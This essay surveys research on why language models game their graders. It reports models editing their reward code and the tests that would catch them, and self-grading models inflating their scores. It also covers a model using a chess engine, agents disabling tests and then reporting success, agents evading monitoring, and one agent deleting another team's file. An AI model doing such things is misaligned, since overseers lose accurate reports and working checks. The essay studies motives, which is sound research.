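Anthropic has checked whether its models think about graders without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues summarise two of its system cards, the reports that a developer publishes alongside a model. According to the card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), a monitor that reads the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. According to the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5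 (June 2026), Fable 5 increasingly distinguished internally between environments that were easier and harder to exploit as training went on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

Turner said that training could produce a reward optimiser if thoughts about reward were already helping the agent to earn it, because training would then strengthen them. In Fable 5, a representation of the grader was present and contributed to the reward. This makes Turner's trash robot a less useful guide to large language models, because the robot never had such thoughts to strengthen. The result doesn't show that Fable 5 valued reward above everything else.

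### Wanted for itself or as a means

We can't tell from a large grader gap whether a model wants approval for its own sake (a terminal reward-seeker) or as a means to something else (an instrumental reward-seeker).

A model that seeks approval as a means to something else would have no reason to please a grader if it were certain that the grader's verdict would never affect its training, its deployment or anything else it cared about. A model that wants approval for its own sake would still try to please that grader. If nobody was grading at all, this second model would have nothing to aim for, and its developers would have little basis for predicting what it would do.

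This test is hard to run because the model has to believe what it learns about the grader. In some scenarios, o3's reasoning had become so elaborate that Schoen and Nitishinskaya struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training or in an evaluation. A model that reasons this way might suspect that the promise "this verdict has no consequences" is itself part of a test by a hidden grader.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes more than two motives that would do well in training and need to be told apart. A model might want high reward over a whole task, want training to reinforce each of its actions, or want developers to deploy it whatever its reward. A model that wanted deployment could still produce a large grader gap if it believed developers deploy the models with the best scores. Redwood thinks experiments could probably spot an idealised reward-seeker at first, but these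 neighbouring motives pose different risks.

On the reference account, a model's goal is fully about the signal only if the model wants approval for its own sake. A model that pleases its grader to protect some other goal is more like the rock-gathering agent in the gridworld. The published experiments don't yet show which of these o3's late checkpoint resembled.

### Habit or reasoning about the grader

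A model can also reward-hack without representing its grader. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always adds an instruction to skip difficult tests. Training could have strengthened this habit without the model representing reward, just as REINFORCE strengthened the robot's push. But a reward-seeker may never hack if it believes that its grader rewards honest work.

The contrasting documents can show that a model responds to beliefs about its grader, but not that those beliefs cause its hacks. After training on the documents, the gpt-oss-120b reward hacker still passed a deliberately impossible test in 39% of attempts, compared with 16% for the original model. It mostly did this by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required. We can't tell from its large grader gap on list comprehensions whether it reasoned that its grader would reward passing the test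 or repeated what had worked before.

A small gap would be hard to interpret too. The researchers had to revise their documents and training method many times before they got reliable results, and in more complex tasks a model often failed to recall the implanted belief. A new model with no gap might be indifferent to its grader, or it might have failed to recall what the grader rewarded.

A more direct experiment would change whether the model believes the tests affect its reward. Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeker might go to great lengths to make certain tests pass, but should put its effort elsewhere if it came to believe they no longer affected its reward. A model that skips tests only out of habit would keep skipping them.

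## When language models tamper with their tests and scores, what are they after?

The late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour to suit a grader it had only read about, but it had no opportunity to alter the grader's code or verdict. Some other models have altered their grader's code or verdict when they had the opportunity.

Suppose the diamond robot has covered its lens with a photograph. It may want the picture itself, or it may have calculated that the photograph earns the most points. Training may have strengthened the arm movement that covers the lens, so the robot repeats it out of habit. Or someone may have told the robot to "get diamonds on camera", and it took them literally. A clearer instruction would stop the robot that took its orders literally but not the one that wants the picture. Anthropic similarly says that a language model that fails to notice a harm needs different safeguards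 from one that notices it and goes ahead.

### From flattery to the reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied whether a language model that learns easy ways to please its grader will go on to tamper with its reward. They trained a model on a sequence of tasks, each with a loophole that earned high reward. At first the model could earn more by echoing a user's political views, then by praising a user's poetry. In later tasks it could edit files, and it earned more by altering a checklist to show work it hadn't done.

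The researchers kept the last task out of training. In it, a person asked the model how many training steps were left, and the model had access to a mock-up of its own training code, including the program that computed its reward. The model rewrote that program in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In 7 of the 45, it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model that had not been trained on the earlier tasks never edited the program in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, we would expect about 137 edits in that many trials, so training on the earlier tasks clearly made tampering more likely.

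A misread instruction is a poor explanation for the model's edits to its reward program, because the person had only asked a question. A goal about the reward explains them better. In one published transcript, the model wrote in its private reasoning that its reward was stuck at 0 and proposed making the program always return 100. But habit could also explain the edits, because training had rewarded the model for changing a file to make its work look better, and the reward program was another file it could change to the same effect.

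A model that reliably pursued higher reward and could see the file that set it should have edited that file far more often than once in 730 trials. So should a model that reliably worked out which action would be most rewarded. If this model had a goal about its reward, then, the goal seldom controlled what it did.

Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that learning to reward-hack can lead a model to misbehave in other ways, as the technology columnist Kurt Knutsson reported.

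### Grading its own work

A model can set its own reward without access to any code if its developers let it grade itself. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting had models write an answer and then grade it between 0 and 1. In one version of the training, that grade was the reward, so inflating it was a simple form of wireheading.

Africa and Ting first worked out when an ideal reward maximiser would do this. They assume that manipulation always earns the maximum reward of 1, that an honest step earns at most r on average, where r is below 1, and that the agent can manipulate at every step. Let γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, be the weight the agent gives to each step relative to the one before it. If it always manipulates, it earns

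1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

If it works honestly for one step and then does whatever pays best, it earns at most

r + γ/(1 − γ).

The first total is larger by at least 1 − r. If honest work earns 0.2, the agent gives up at least 0.8 with every honest step, however far ahead it plans. Ring and Orseau's agent had to assign a fairly high probability to its delusion box existing before it would use it. No such threshold applies here, because the assumptions guarantee that manipulation works and rule out later punishment.

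The experiment used two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. The training had three versions.

| Version | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score |
| Self-grade | Yes | The model's own grade |

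Comparing the last two versions separates the effect of controlling the reward from ordinary overconfidence. On summaries, the models' grades exceeded their real scores by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward, and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 under self-grading, but its accuracy on summaries, measured by overlap with a reference summary, was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control version.

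Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that a sure reward is more attractive when the task is ambiguous. A simpler possibility is that an accurate model has less room to inflate its score. If a model gets 80% of reviews right and always gives itself a 1, its inflation is only 0.20.

The models ended up close to the best policy for the objective they were trained on, as the exploitation account predicts, but they didn't have to reason about reward to get there. The honest and self-grade versions used the same prompt, so a model couldn't tell from the prompt whether its grade counted. The difference came from training with REINFORCE. When the grade counted, a high grade brought a high reward, so training made high grades more likely. It also made the summaries that came before those grades more likely, whether they were good or bad, which probably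 helps explain why the summaries got worse.

So the exploitation account describes what training led the models to do, and habit is enough to explain why they kept doing it. Researchers could follow up by telling a trained model that its grade no longer affects anything and checking whether it still inflates the grade. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate grades that don't set their reward, for instance to influence whether their developers deploy them.

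### What counts as "your ability"?

Chess became a common test of cheating in 2025. That year, in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told language models to beat a chess engine, which plays far better than any person. Reasoning models such as o3 often hacked the game by default. Older models such as GPT-4o did so only after the researchers told them normal play wouldn't work.

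Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated Dean Valentine's later version of the test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra was told in its prompt that it was "being evaluated on your ability to play chess" against the best algorithms. A win scored 1, and a draw or a loss scored 0. Astra used the chess engine in its environment to choose its moves in all 20 games. It won 19, drew one and never mentioned the engine in its final output.

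Hoang wondered whether this apparent cheating came from Astra reading "your ability" differently from how the testers meant it. If you were asked to show your ability to multiply large numbers, you would leave your calculator in your bag for a teacher but probably use it for an employer. OpenAI trained Astra to use tools, so Astra could reasonably have counted the tools in its environment as part of its ability.

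Hoang therefore linked the phrase to a short definition that described "your own ability" as what you can do through your own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The scoring rule stayed the same, and the definition didn't mention engines. Astra read the definition, played five games without using the engine, and lost them all. Hoang then tried 41 shorter changes three times each and tested the five most promising ones on ten fresh games.

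| Wording | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| "Your ability", undefined | 20 of 20 |
| "Your own ability", with the full definition | 0 of 5 |
| "Your own reasoning" in place of "your ability" | 1 of 10 |
| Three one-line definitions that mention reasoning | 0 of 10 each |
| A one-line definition, "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

The result suggests that Astra was uncertain whether the instruction referred to Astra alone or to Astra with its tools. That uncertainty is different from having a goal about a signal. A model could have the goal of showing its ability, as the testers asked, and still use the engine because it misunderstood what they were testing.

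The definition also made Astra lose almost all of its points. If Astra had simply wanted the highest score under the stated rule, it should have kept using the engine, since a win was still worth 1 and a loss 0. The change is therefore evidence that Astra wasn't rationally pursuing that score. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model could also take the definition as a clue to what a hidden grader would reward, and one with a large grader gap might stop using the engine for that reason.

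A third possibility is that Astra already knew the engine was not allowed, and the definition reminded it. The definition ends with a request to rely on "your own mind", which is close to a rule against using the engine. Astra did not mention the engine, which fits this explanation, but a model that thought the engine was allowed might not have mentioned it either.

Five games are enough to show that the wording mattered, but not how much. Astra used the engine in all 20 games without the definition and in none of the five with it, which would be extremely unlikely if the definition made no difference. But if Astra's true rate of engine use with the definition were 45%, it would still play five games without the engine about one time in twenty. Even for a wording with no engine use in ten games, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

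The results also come from one model and one task, and the starting rate depends on the set-up. In echohive's small pilot, *Astra Chess Reward Hacking* (2026), Astra used the engine in only 3 of 10 games with the original prompt.

In a comment on Hoang's post, Brendan Long objected that an AI that needs such exact wording is dangerous anyway. Hoang could try dozens of phrasings and keep the ones that worked, but a user needs to know beforehand that a request will have the intended effect. That is a good reason not to trust such a model, but it isn't evidence about the model's motive.

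### Knowing the rule and breaking it

A model is less likely to have misread its task when the rules are explicit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs cybersecurity tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters while staying within a stated scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat at least sometimes. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each.

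When AISI's researchers asked the models about their actions afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed. AISI accepts that some may have misunderstood, which is easy to believe when a test tells a model to hack one system but not the one beside it. But misunderstanding can't explain the cases AISI found where a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

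Coding agents have done the same in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting success in about 2% of them and evading monitoring in about another 2%. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them. In one session, an agent deleted a failing test, then reported that it had finished converting the tests.

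These agents understood enough to know they shouldn't tamper, but we can't tell whether they wanted the verdict for its own sake. An agent could instead disable a test because training had strengthened that response to failing tests and its reasoning had too little influence to stop it. We can't rely on the reasons models give, because a model could write the same rationale whether it believed it or was making an excuse. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a set of tasks for agents that use tools, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which suggests that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

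A direct way to test whether models cheat because they misread the rules is to state the rules too plainly to miss. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that explicit instructions not to cheat cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some cheating remained, so misreading can't be the whole explanation.

We can't yet conclude that misreading caused the rest, because the strictest prompt also warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. A model trying to pass would have had a reason to stop if it believed the warning, even if it had understood the rule from the start. Hoang's definition carried no penalty, so it tested more cleanly how the model understood the words, though on a far smaller scale. An experiment could combine the two by giving every model the same rule and threatening only half of them with failure.

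### Copying a rejected cheat

A model that cheats to get a good verdict should stop using a cheat once it learns that the grader rejects it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see their teammates' submissions. In some experiments, Vaid varied only whether a teammate's cheat was labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

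Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labeled as accepted. A goal of getting work accepted would explain this, but most agents also copied a cheat labeled as rejected, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. A model pursuing only acceptance should have tried something else, unless it treated the label as unreliable or found no honest way to pass.

Imitation explains this better. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given, and a teammate's submission is an example of how to do the task. The example could also mislead an agent about the rules, much as people often infer what a workplace allows from what their colleagues do. Neither explanation requires the agent to care about the verdict.

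The effect carried over to new tasks. Vaid gave agents a new problem with no submissions to copy. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. These agents may have learned that cheating gets accepted, or they may have just picked up cheating as a way of working. Repeating this part of the experiment with a rejected cheat would help distinguish the two explanations.

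A similar test changes what a model knows about being observed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

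Fable 5.1's persistence looks like habit (what *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* calls "reward-instilled reflexes") rather than flexible pursuit of reward. Fable 5.2 looks more flexible, and it may have cheated less because it expected a grader to penalize cheating. But the extra line also told the model that its method mattered, so Fable 5.2 may just have read its instructions more carefully. peralice ran the test over a couple of days in a single environment and calls the result very tentative.

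### What a cheating rate measures

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 current models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports figures from the whole range in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
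| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Cheating in this sense includes tampering with the scorer, but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. The deletion did free up space, so no signal was false. The agent is closer to a robot that throws out someone else's diamonds to clear the goal area than to one that covers its lens.

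The rates also depend heavily on the scenarios. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate in Gray Swan's tests, but on a different benchmark, peralice found average rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 0.8%, while GPT-6 Astra cheated at chess 20 times out of 20. The two versions may differ, but an average over 25 scenarios could also hide a single kind of task on which a model nearly always cheats.

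Even a perfectly measured tampering rate wouldn't show a model's motive. A model that seeks reward could tamper only 0.8% of the time if it expected its grader to reward honest work, and another model could reach 62.8% just by repeating a few tricks that were rewarded in training.

Test tampering seems to account for only a small share of what goes wrong in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents users reported in public posts. An automatic classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45, or 1.2%, as test tampering. Nobody has verified the reports, and they probably undercount tampering, because a user whose tests all pass has little reason to check whether the agent changed them.
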